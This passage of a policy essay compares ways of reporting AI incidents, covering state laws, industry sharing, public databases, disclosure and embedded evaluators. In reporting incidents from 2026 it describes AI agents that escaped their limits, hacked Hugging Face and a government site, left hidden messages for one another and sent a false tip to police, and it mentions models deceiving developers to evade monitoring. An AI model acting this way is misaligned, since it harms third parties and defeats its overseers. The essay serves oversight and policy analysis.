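The programme goes well beyond a duty to file a report. GovAI points out that even the EU, which received notice of the Hugging Face incident, does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons across the industry. A regulator that adopted only the first two recommendations would get more reports, but each would contain only what the developer knew and chose to write down. Investigators with access to preserved logs could check those reports, but they would cost much more than an online form, and New York's office hired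 its first full-time employee only in September.

### Cost, haste and paperwork

Critics of mandatory reporting point to the burden it places on companies, but filling in California's form takes little work once a company knows what happened. Monitoring and securing models takes much more. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's new safeguards for training and evaluation needed "substantial engineering work", delayed research and used a meaningful amount of computing power.

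Monitoring costs could still burden some companies more than others. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that large companies may already have the systems and money to absorb such costs, while their competitors may not. A rule that OpenAI asked for could therefore protect its lead. Supporters can reply that few small firms meet the laws' thresholds, since a training run of 10²⁶ operations probably costs tens of millions of dollars, and that California fines only large firms. This is a good answer for the current reporting duty but would be a weaker one for continuous monitoring of every training run. A law that required such monitoring would need to set its thresholds with smaller developers in mind.

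Short deadlines raise a different problem, because early reports are often wrong. OpenAI's first public statement on Hugging Face, for example, was misleading about who had noticed the attack first. A regulator that acted on a mistaken report could pursue the wrong cause or alarm people needlessly. The Frontier Model Forum wants information to reach the right recipients in a form they can act on, and a guess made within three days may not meet that standard.

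The usual remedy is to separate the first notice from the full account. California and New York both let developers amend a report but don't require them to, so a mistaken first report can go uncorrected. The European Code handles this better because it requires updates and a final report. The first notice can then be brief and uncertain, and officials know to treat it as provisional. Even an incomplete message from OpenAI on 5 July, when the company found that agents had taken over an internal service, could have given an authority six days to ask questions before the attack on Hugging Face began.

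The strongest objection to the current laws is that companies may file their reports on time but include little that officials can learn from. A company that fears a penalty has reason to let its lawyers write the shortest report that meets the requirements. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but a cautious lawyer may still leave out a tentative explanation of what went wrong.

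Singer and colleagues defend the California approach as a way to learn. Early rules may lock in policies that don't work, they argue, but delay leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to let companies design their own safeguards, give government the means to check their claims, and produce evidence for later decisions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined this "trust but verify" approach. It depends on reports that contain evidence, but California's form doesn't cover the cause of an incident or the repair. The objection therefore seems a stronger reason to ask for more in reports and investigate some of them, as GovAI proposes, than to leave reporting voluntary.

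### What the authorities have published

Very little is public about how these laws are working. California's portal is open, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page says developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the entry for it in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no filed report. Cal OES is not late, but after eleven months of SB 53 the state has not published the number of reports it has received.

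The wait will be longer in New York, where the first annual report on AI safety is due in 2028, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. In the EU, the notice about Hugging Face is public knowledge, but GovAI's source for it is a European Commission video.

California's January summary may be hard to interpret. It will cover only critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the threshold excluded what did happen, or that a developer failed to report. The law requires the summary to be anonymous, but if the count is one or two, a useful description could reveal which company had the incident, because so few companies train models at this scale.

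## The case for voluntary, confidential sharing

A company that has an incident in California can take up to 15 days to report it, and other developers will probably never see the report. Supporters of voluntary sharing want developers to talk to one another earlier, when an engineer has noticed something odd but can't yet explain it. They argue that early, candid information does the most to prevent harm, and that companies will stop sharing it if doing so leads to penalties, lawsuits or lost business.

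The Frontier Model Forum argues on behalf of its members that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value once participants fear regulators, competitors or the courts. Doubts about what the law allows companies to share make this worse. The Forum would therefore reserve mandatory reports for precisely defined events and leave false positives, near misses and other weak signals to voluntary channels. It argues that if a mandate covered these weak signals too, authorities would struggle to find the serious reports among the trivial ones.

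In late May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's teams noticed the agents' message board. OpenAI had no clear legal duty in the United States to tell anyone, but an engineer could have asked people at other companies whether their agents were leaving messages for one another. By then Anthropic's records contained evidence of at least one break-in that nobody had noticed, and the question might have prompted someone to look. But if the question could later turn up in a lawsuit or a newspaper, a cautious lawyer would probably have stopped the engineer from asking it.

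Confidentiality can also make sharing profitable. The developer in the earlier example would lose $5 million by disclosing a failure and save $1 million on the repair. Most of that loss comes from customers and lawyers hearing about the failure. If only other developers hear about it, the loss might fall to $500,000, and the company would gain $500,000 by sharing. The ten other developers would still save $1 million each, and no authority would have to catch and fine a company that kept quiet. However, a company would gain even more by using everyone else's warnings and contributing none of its own, so a sharing group needs some way to make its members contribute.

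Some evidence suggests that organisations share more when they get something back. After a national exercise that simulated cyberattacks, CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) concluded that wider and faster information sharing by the federal government could encourage organisations to report attacks sooner. This finding is only suggestive for AI, because it comes from an exercise and concerns reports to government about ordinary cyberattacks.

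### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Forum's member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. The Forum calls it the first of its kind. Six companies have taken part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The information they share must fall into one of three categories. The last column of the table gives invented examples.

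| Category | What it covers | What a member might share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Ways to get around a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data | A disguised request that gets a model to help with a dangerous pathogen |
| Threats | Attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and the people behind them | Signs that a particular group is trying to steal a model |
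| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking, weapons development and autonomous action | A model's newly discovered ability to break out of a test environment |

The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It warns that a vague mandate leads to a flood of low-value messages, while important ones reach nobody because no one is assigned to receive them. Narrow categories also let the Forum bring together the teams that work on a particular problem. The drawback is that many ordinary harms fall outside the agreement. The pharmacy chatbot's unit error, for example, is a weakness in an AI system but probably not one of the "most serious and distinctive risks" that the agreement targets.

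Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. They can use it to detect threats, monitor for misuse and strange behaviour, fix weaknesses in their own systems, strengthen safeguards and plan responses to incidents. They can also use it in model evaluations, safety research, internal policies and safety training for models. If one company shared the disguised request about a pathogen, the others could try it on their own models, train those models to refuse it and search their logs for users who had attempted it. The nine purposes do not include telling customers that the first company's model was unsafe.

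These limits probably also help with antitrust law. Competitors who exchange information about prices, product plans or release dates risk accusations of collusion, and an agreement among the largest AI developers would attract regulators' attention even if its purpose was safety. If members can discuss only defined risks and use what they learn only for safety, it is easier to show that the exchange does not restrain competition. The Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to allow candid discussion while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law, but it does not describe them in its brief. Information about dangerous capabilities must be especially awkward to handle, since a method that reveals a model's hacking ability could also help a rival build a better hacking model.

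The Forum calls the results of the first year "promising". It says shared information led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms and helped produce practical resources for dealing with misuse. But in its brief, the Forum does not name any of these improvements or say how many warnings members exchanged. It plans to bring in other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments.

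The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of the agreement. All four developers whose models are known to have broken into other organisations that year belonged to the pilot. An agent that escapes its limits and hacks other systems fits the Forum's list of dangerous capabilities. Yet Anthropic searched its test records only after the Hugging Face attack was in the news. Either OpenAI had not told the other members about the behaviour it saw in May and June, or it had and the warning did not lead Anthropic to search.

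The first explanation seems more likely. OpenAI's incident-response leaders had not heard of the message board by early July, so whoever represented the company in the Forum may not have known either. A company that has agreed to share warnings cannot share one that has not reached the right people inside it. Mandatory reporting has the same weakness, although a legal deadline at least gives managers a reason to ask their staff what they have seen.

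### How an ISAC works

Many industries share warnings through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. ISACs grew out of a 1998 US presidential directive that encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up centres for exchanging information about threats. The financial industry's centre, FS-ISAC, opened the next year. It is a nonprofit funded by its members and now serves thousands of financial firms.

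Suppose a bank finds malicious software in an email to its staff. It can send the details to FS-ISAC without revealing its name to other members. Analysts check the report, compare it with others, and send members a warning with technical details they can load into their own defences. A bank that has never seen the email can then block it the same day. The analysts may also notice that five small reports describe one large campaign, which none of the five banks could have worked out alone.

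Each warning has a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common scheme that sets how far recipients may share it. Only the people who receive a red warning directly may see it. Recipients may share an amber warning within their organisation and, if necessary, with its clients. They may share a green warning with the wider community and a clear one with anyone. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is labelled clear.

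Attacks on large US banks in 2012 show both the use and the limits of such warnings. That September, attackers began flooding the banks' websites with traffic, and within days FS-ISAC raised the industry's threat level from "elevated" to "high". Wells Fargo, U.S. Bancorp and PNC came under attack the following week. They had been warned, but they did not yet have enough capacity to absorb the traffic, and their customers had trouble reaching the sites.

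The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 later gave this kind of sharing more legal protection. It shielded companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they exchanged cyber threat information under its rules, and it limited how regulators could use what companies gave to the government. Congress set the law to expire after ten years, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before a short renewal. Because the Act was written for cyber threats, it might cover a method for breaking a model's safeguards, but it is hard to see how it would cover an agent that sends a false tip to the police.

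The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, together with NIST's AI centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and it would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Its members would presumably include many banks, hospitals and power companies that use AI. It could warn a hospital about a flaw in a model the hospital relies on, which the Forum's pilot is not set up to do. It would be less suited to frank conversation between developers about an unexplained result, because each additional member makes a leak more likely.

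An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI developers alone would have too few members to keep reports reliably anonymous. Removing the sender's name works among thousands of banks, but six AI companies could often guess who sent a report because they know one another's products and many of one another's staff. They would have to rely on trust and on rules about how others may use the information.

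### How experts ranked information sharing

Experts in AI security think better sharing should be a priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, researchers from RAND, the testing firm Irregular and several other organisations held structured interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. They then refined the results in an expert workshop. Participants identified areas where progress would improve AI security and ranked them twice, by importance and by cost-effectiveness.

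The experts ranked "Advance information and incident sharing" second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They ranked it sixth for cost-effectiveness, where a public library of security resources came first. Incident response plans ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The experts apparently thought sharing would be more valuable than response plans, which they saw as a cheap improvement, but also more expensive.

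The ranking supports voluntary, confidential sharing only indirectly. The item covers trusted systems for exchanging threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons among labs, the wider industry and government. An expert who wanted mandatory reports could have ranked it as highly as one who wanted private talks between companies. The sample was also small, and people who work in security may be more familiar with ISACs than people who study topics such as consumer harm.

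Irregular helped design the interviews and the workshop, and it sells testing and auditing services to AI developers. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market, but the ones it names concern testing, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships, not information sharing. RAND also gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for signs of bias, so the conflict of interest is probably a minor problem for this part of the ranking.

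### Telling the government voluntarily

Developers can share information with the government as well as with one another, and US agencies have spent much of 2026 working out how developers should do this. NIST held a workshop on AI incident management on 14 May. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the opening slides, traced the work to the AI Action Plan, which asked the government to build AI into existing public and private sector incident response plans. The Frontier Model Forum told participants that it was not involved in mandatory reporting.

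NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced the report (IR 8621) of a workshop in which more than 400 people took part. NIST now intends to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources for model developers. It also plans work on collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and deciding which tasks belong to developers, deployers and users. The year's main break-ins were already public when NIST published the report, and its work on information sharing was still at the planning stage.

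NIST, NSA and CISA had issued more immediate advice in October. Their guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices in the last stage, numbered 8 to 10, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use such systems to adopt the guidance.

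Anthropic had done all three things in the Philadelphia case, shortly before the guidance came out. The reporting practices would have helped less in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI did not know for days that it had anything to report. Several of the earlier practices might have helped more, such as restricting agents' access to the internet, monitoring for unexpected activity and rehearsing the response to an incident, including the reports.

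The guidance also leaves developers to decide which "control incidents" deserve a notice. The agencies say some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, and they list severity scores as an area for future work. In the meantime, they advise each organisation to set its own criteria. Two developers that had the same incident could therefore decide differently about whether to tell the government, and both could say they had followed the guidance.

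The White House plans a more direct channel. Its Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its October meeting.

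Even so, companies may not feel free to stay out of the system. That same week, the task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning may speed up notices about incidents a company cannot hide. It could also discourage a company from mentioning a problem it found late, because reporting it would immediately show officials that the notice was delayed. Companies might also hesitate to give a defence official details of an unrepaired flaw, since US agencies have sometimes kept software flaws secret for their own use.

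The system has no public start date. In early December, the six companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to deadlines for other safety measures. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists safety teams, external auditors and a roadmap for technical controls due by 31 December, followed by minimum internal standards and, if possible, a board review by 31 January. None of these deadlines concerns incident reporting. Four of the six signatories also belong to the Forum's sharing pilot, but SpaceX and Nvidia do not. Amazon and Microsoft are in the pilot but did not join the December deadlines. A developer in only one group could therefore miss a warning shared only with the other.

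### What members leave out, and who is left out

A voluntary arrangement lets each company choose what to share, and the most embarrassing failures are the easiest to leave out. Defenders can answer that members deal with one another repeatedly, so if the others discover that a company withheld a warning, they may stop sharing with it. That depends on the others finding out. A member could also argue that an event did not fit the three categories, or that its staff had not finished investigating. Laws leave companies some of the same discretion, because the company usually decides first whether an event meets the threshold. But a regulator can investigate that decision, and the Forum has not described any comparable power over its members.

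Outsiders cannot see what members share or check whether it makes anyone safer. The details of an unrepaired flaw have to stay secret, but the Forum could publish, without helping attackers, how many warnings its members exchanged in a year, how many led to a repair and how long the repairs took. An auditor bound by confidentiality could check these figures against the records. Without something like this, outsiders have to take the Forum's word that its first year was promising, and its members benefit if lawmakers believe it.

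The people affected by an incident may also not hear about it. Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police and the Australian government were not part of the Forum's pilot. The Forum's summary of the nine permitted uses does not include warning potential victims. A member that learned from another company how agents were breaking into websites could improve its own defences, but it might need permission to warn the websites' owners. The company that shared the information would still be free to warn them, but it could do so only if it knew whom its agents had reached. OpenAI did not know this for the first nine days of the Hugging Face case.

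Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, similarly complains that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies did consider victims, in practice 8 and in their advice to open a channel for outsiders, but the guidance gives victims no right to a notice, a deadline or any evidence. A company that finds an unknown agent in its network still has to work out whose channel to use.

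## The case for open reporting by users, researchers and civil society

Hugging Face got around this problem in July by publishing what it knew. Supporters of open reporting want many more people to be able to do the same, including people who have no security team and don't know which company made the system that harmed them.

Supporters of open reporting argue that outsiders see harms that a developer's staff will miss. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues write in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that many AI risks depend heavily on context and may become apparent only after release. For example, a nurse who knows a patient will notice that a chatbot's summary of the medical notes has left out an allergy. A tester at the developer, who has never met the patient, would see only a fluent summary. Developers may also have reason not to look hard for harms, since any they find can delay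 a product or turn up in a lawsuit.

Public reports also let outsiders check whether a problem was fixed. If a parent publicly reports that a pharmacy's chatbot gives the wrong dose when a child's weight is entered in pounds, a journalist can repeat the test six months later and see whether the error is still there. Had the parent complained privately, only the pharmacy would know whether it did anything. Other developers can also learn from a public report without waiting for an official to pass on a warning.

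Reports from the public are also fairly cheap for a government to collect. Gailmard and colleagues compare the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with the $4 billion Amazon invested in Anthropic. An agency that small can read reports from users even though it cannot inspect many systems itself.

The incidents of 2026 support only part of this argument. Outsiders uncovered OpenAI's agents on the German wiki and at the US Education Department. But Anthropic found its three break-ins and the false tip in Philadelphia by searching its own records, which no member of the public could have done.

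### What the public databases contain

The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database. Its founder, the engineer Sean McGregor, began work on it in late 2018 and modelled it on aviation's archives of past accidents. Anyone can submit a link to a news story or another public account. Editors then decide whether it describes an AI incident and whether that incident is already in the database. A car crash that eight newspapers covered counts as one incident with eight reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the database's size on 13 October 2025 at 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports.

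The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search news articles for possible incidents and group articles that seem to describe the same event. This produces a much larger collection, but people check each entry less closely.

Both databases depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, warn that the AI Incident Database leaves out many minor events and gives too much weight to prominent ones. Journalists will almost certainly cover a fatal crash involving a self-driving car but not a wrong dose that a pharmacist corrects at the counter. The experts whose discussions The Future Society summarised were also concerned that incidents tend to surface late when they come to light through journalism, social media and lawsuits.

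Reading a trend into the number of entries is therefore risky. Suppose a database lists 20 harms from a chatbot one year and 40 the next. If three times as many people used the chatbot in the second year, the rate of reported harm per user fell by a third. If journalists had also become twice as likely to cover each harm, the true rate fell by two-thirds. The database contains neither the number of users nor the share of harms that journalists covered.

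Abraham and colleagues used self-driving cars to test how much could be learned from the database alone. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also has figures for the distance driven, which gave the researchers reliable data to compare with the news. They found 75 incidents in the database between July 2014 and February 2025. More than half of the months had none, and the average delay before a report was 170 days. The researchers concluded that statistical models could not establish the risk from such data by themselves. They suggest that a panel of experts instead use the data to place each kind of harm in one of six phases, from no known cases through rapid growth to rare and under control. Public health agencies did something similar during COVID-19, when their case counts were also incomplete.

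A database can also make a claim seem better supported than it is. In early 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog said that fraud using deepfakes had become "a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues themselves cite this as a reason to take more care over such announcements.

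### Why companies and governments did not join

McGregor meant the database to rely on the news only temporarily. The plan was for companies and governments to collect incidents themselves and share them in a connected network. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years this network has not formed as its founders hoped, and tries to explain why.

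McGregor mainly blames liability for companies' reluctance to document harm from their AI systems. People who sue for damages have to show harm, and their lawyers could demand a company's honest internal account of what its AI system did wrong and use it in court. This risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies still collect user complaints and bug reports, which McGregor calls "incident analogues" because they contain much of the same information as incident reports without describing it as harm.

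Governments have collected and distributed information about software flaws for decades, and most people accept that this helps companies as well as the public. Doing the same for harmful products is politically harder, because the information can increase the liabilities of powerful companies, and those companies resist. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would create a path to federal incident reporting, but McGregor expects its definitions and thresholds to be hard to agree on.

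McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. Governments should start with AI security incidents and label them as such, then broaden the collection once they have the capacity.

This advice is realistic, but it gives up much of what open reporting was supposed to achieve. If the lessons stay inside the company, the parents of the sick child cannot find out whether the pharmacy had seen the same mistake before. A government that started with security would record the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the child's overdose. McGregor's explanation rests on conversations and legal reasoning, since nobody has measured how many companies would share incidents if they could not be sued over them.

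### One report to every affected developer

News databases mostly record harm that has already happened. Researchers who find a flaw before then need a way to tell the people who can fix it, and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others, proposed borrowing one from software security. The process is called coordinated disclosure, and its AI version has three main steps:

1. The researcher fills in a standard report, which identifies the system and describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and whom it could harm.
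2. A coordinating body sends the report to every developer whose models may have the same flaw.
3. The developers get a limited time to fix the flaw before the researcher publishes it.

The time limit before publication is a compromise. Immediate publication would let attackers use the flaw before anyone had fixed it, but a developer that could delay publication indefinitely would have less reason to fix it quickly. In software security the limit is often between 45 and 90 days. The right limit for AI is less clear, because a developer may be able to block one harmful request in an afternoon but need months to retrain a model to refuse every variation of it.

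For the second step, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a subscription system in which each report would have tags. Meta could subscribe to all reports tagged Llama 3.3, one of its models, and a government agency could subscribe to all reports about cybersecurity. A company would then hear of a relevant flaw even if the researcher hadn't thought to contact it.

Suppose a researcher discovers a sentence that gets five companies' models to ignore their safeguards. At present the researcher has to find five channels and fill in five different forms. In their later work on FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues found that forms ranged from 7 fields (one of OpenAI's) to 53 (the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems). Some people post such tricks on social media instead.

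FLARE-AI is a working version of the standard report. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on its design. People who file reports wanted a short form and people who receive them wanted plenty of detail, so the form requires only six fields and shows others, up to a total of 30, depending on the first answers. The researcher can then send the report to several developers, coordinating bodies and databases at once, or download it and deal with them directly.

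A better reporting form does not oblige a developer to fix anything. It also works only if researchers dare to use it, which depends partly on whether a company can sue them for breaking its terms of use during a test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside researchers can usually test only what a company has released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

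Anthropic began trying this in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it was giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that outsiders can examine that material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

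OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

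These evaluators can see much more than other outsiders, but the companies keep some control over what the evaluators publish. The table lists the terms of three of these arrangements and, for comparison, the terms under which METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

| Evaluator | What the company can do | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post | METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve it |
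| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls into them, but cannot veto findings | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether its findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo needs its confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say | Apollo can explain how redactions or a refusal to confirm limit its conclusions |
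| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions, approves Transluce's embedded staff and bars results about models it uses only internally | Transluce can say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and gives the full report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosure periods, during which it can ask an evaluator to delay publication.

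METR's first major report under the Anthropic agreement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a right to redact can matter. It examined how far AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers cannot check it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

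The restriction on Transluce is more worrying for incident reporting, since most of the year's break-ins involved models still in training or testing. If Transluce found a similar danger in a model OpenAI used only internally, it could tell the board committee, which may be able to act, but could not publish the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

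### Complaints that someone has to answer

Most of these channels let people report a problem but don't require anyone to reply. European and British law contain two models that require a reply, though neither was written for AI developers.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national authority can recognise an organisation as a "trusted flagger" if the organisation is good at identifying illegal content and independent of online platforms. Platforms must give its notices priority and decide on them without undue delay. The organisation must publish a yearly report on its notices, and the authority can withdraw its status if too many of them are vague or wrong. Experts' notices are handled faster, and others can still report content the ordinary way. But the system only covers illegal content on platforms, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot's dangerous advice about doses.

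In the UK, government-designated consumer groups can make a "super-complaint" about a feature of a market that seems to be significantly harming consumers. The competition authority must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice made one about payment protection insurance, which lenders had sold to many people who could never claim on it. The authority replied in time and opened a study, but restrictions on selling the insurance alongside loans took years. The Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar route for complaints to Ofcom, which regulates online services.

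A super-complaint about AI could work well for harm spread thinly over many people. A pharmacy may treat a wrong dose as an isolated mistake. A children's charity that had collected 30 such cases from different pharmacies could show that they had the same cause, and a regulator would have to say within 90 days what it intended to do. That would be far too slow if an agent were breaking into a company's network.

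A consultation gives outsiders less power. The agency chooses the subject and the timing, and it can hear everyone's views without changing anything. Participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents, for instance, could not use it to make NIST answer a complaint about a particular system.

New state laws in California and New York let the public submit reports, but California's requires officials to review only the developers' reports and merely allows them to review the public's. In New York, according to IRMI, a report must explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident. Unlike a developer's lawyers, a worried parent probably can't do that.

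### Open models and agents

In their October 2026 memo *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab argue that New York's law covers too few of the organisations that will see AI go wrong, because its threshold is based on computing power. By early 2026 people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. About half of the downloaded agents could operate in unrestricted environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Meta's agent system, Muse, gained more than four million users soon after its release in September.

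Suppose a small accounting firm downloads an open model, connects it to the firm's email and bank account, and lets it pay invoices. The agent starts paying forged ones. The model's developer cannot see this, because the model runs on the firm's computer. New York's law does not require the firm to report the problem, because the firm did not train a model. The model may also have been too small for the law to cover its developer. Only the firm, its bank or an unpaid supplier will know that anything is wrong.

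Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the firm that deploys the agent. They also warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to limit this problem. If they are right, accounts from people an agent has affected are a valuable check on what investigators learn from the agent itself.

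The weakness of this approach is that independence is much harder to measure than computing power. An official can estimate how much computation went into a model, but an agent's permissions may change within a day, from only drafting emails to sending money. A reporting duty based on what agents can do would also apply to thousands of small firms that have never heard of incident reporting. Matias and Zhang propose making reporting less burdensome and developing common standards for reports and the investigations that follow. They also want strong standards for conflicts of interest, because they think New York's law gives some organisations an incentive not to report. These measures would help, but a voluntary channel may be a more sensible start for small firms than a legal duty.

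### Noise, mistakes and dangerous details

A channel open to everyone will receive many reports that are trivial, duplicated or unrelated to AI. Gailmard and colleagues warn that overly broad or unclear requirements can swamp a system with poor data or discourage people from taking part. Like the Frontier Model Forum, they would keep mandatory reporting narrow and leave lesser harms to voluntary channels. This is therefore more an objection to how a public channel is designed than to having one. Sorting questions at the start of a form, like those in FLARE-AI, can reduce the burden, as can giving priority to organisations with a good record, although somebody still has to read the reports.

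False reports are harder to deal with. An angry customer may exaggerate, a competitor may invent a fault, and an AI agent may report something that never happened. The Philadelphia police received their false tip through a public web form, and there is no reason to think a form for AI incidents would be safer. A public database can label a claim as unconfirmed, ask for evidence and give the company a chance to respond before publication. If the researchers who found the agents on the German wiki had given OpenAI a few days to reply before the story ran, the company would have had to address the substance of their findings.

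Publication can also spread dangerous information. Coordinated disclosure deals with much of this risk when a developer can repair the flaw in time, and a public report can describe the danger without giving the exact method. Neither measure works as well for open models. Even if the developer releases a corrected version, people will keep using old copies, and the method will still work on them after the 90-day disclosure period ends. For a flaw that helps someone make a weapon, it may be right never to publish the details.

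Saving or sending evidence can put the person reporting a problem at legal risk. For example, if a model produces images of child sexual abuse, a person who saves or forwards them as proof may be committing a crime. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that only one, the AI Incident Database, gave any guidance on this.

Most outsiders see too little to explain what went wrong. A user can report a strange answer but can't tell whether the model, the app or the user's own settings caused it. Evaluators inside companies can get closer to the cause, but they have to accept limits on what they publish. Independent groups are freer to publish. Transluce didn't need OpenAI's approval to announce the attempted hack on the Education Department's website, and it plans to continue such public investigations alongside its work inside the company.

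## Whether near misses must be reported, and where to set the threshold

Transluce found an attempted hack at the US Education Department. The attempt failed, so it was a near miss, and no state law clearly required anyone to report it. GovAI wants the law to cover near misses, while the Frontier Model Forum would leave them to voluntary sharing. They disagree about the reporting threshold, the conditions an event must meet before somebody has to report it. The AI Incident Database already accepts reports of near misses from anybody.

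### What the current definitions cover

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the definition's four branches require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only under further conditions.

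| Text | What triggers a report | Must harm occur? | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; or deception that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Yes, except for deception | Only through the deception branch |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | Not mentioned |
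| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | A breach is enough | Developers use them to reassess risk but need not report them separately |
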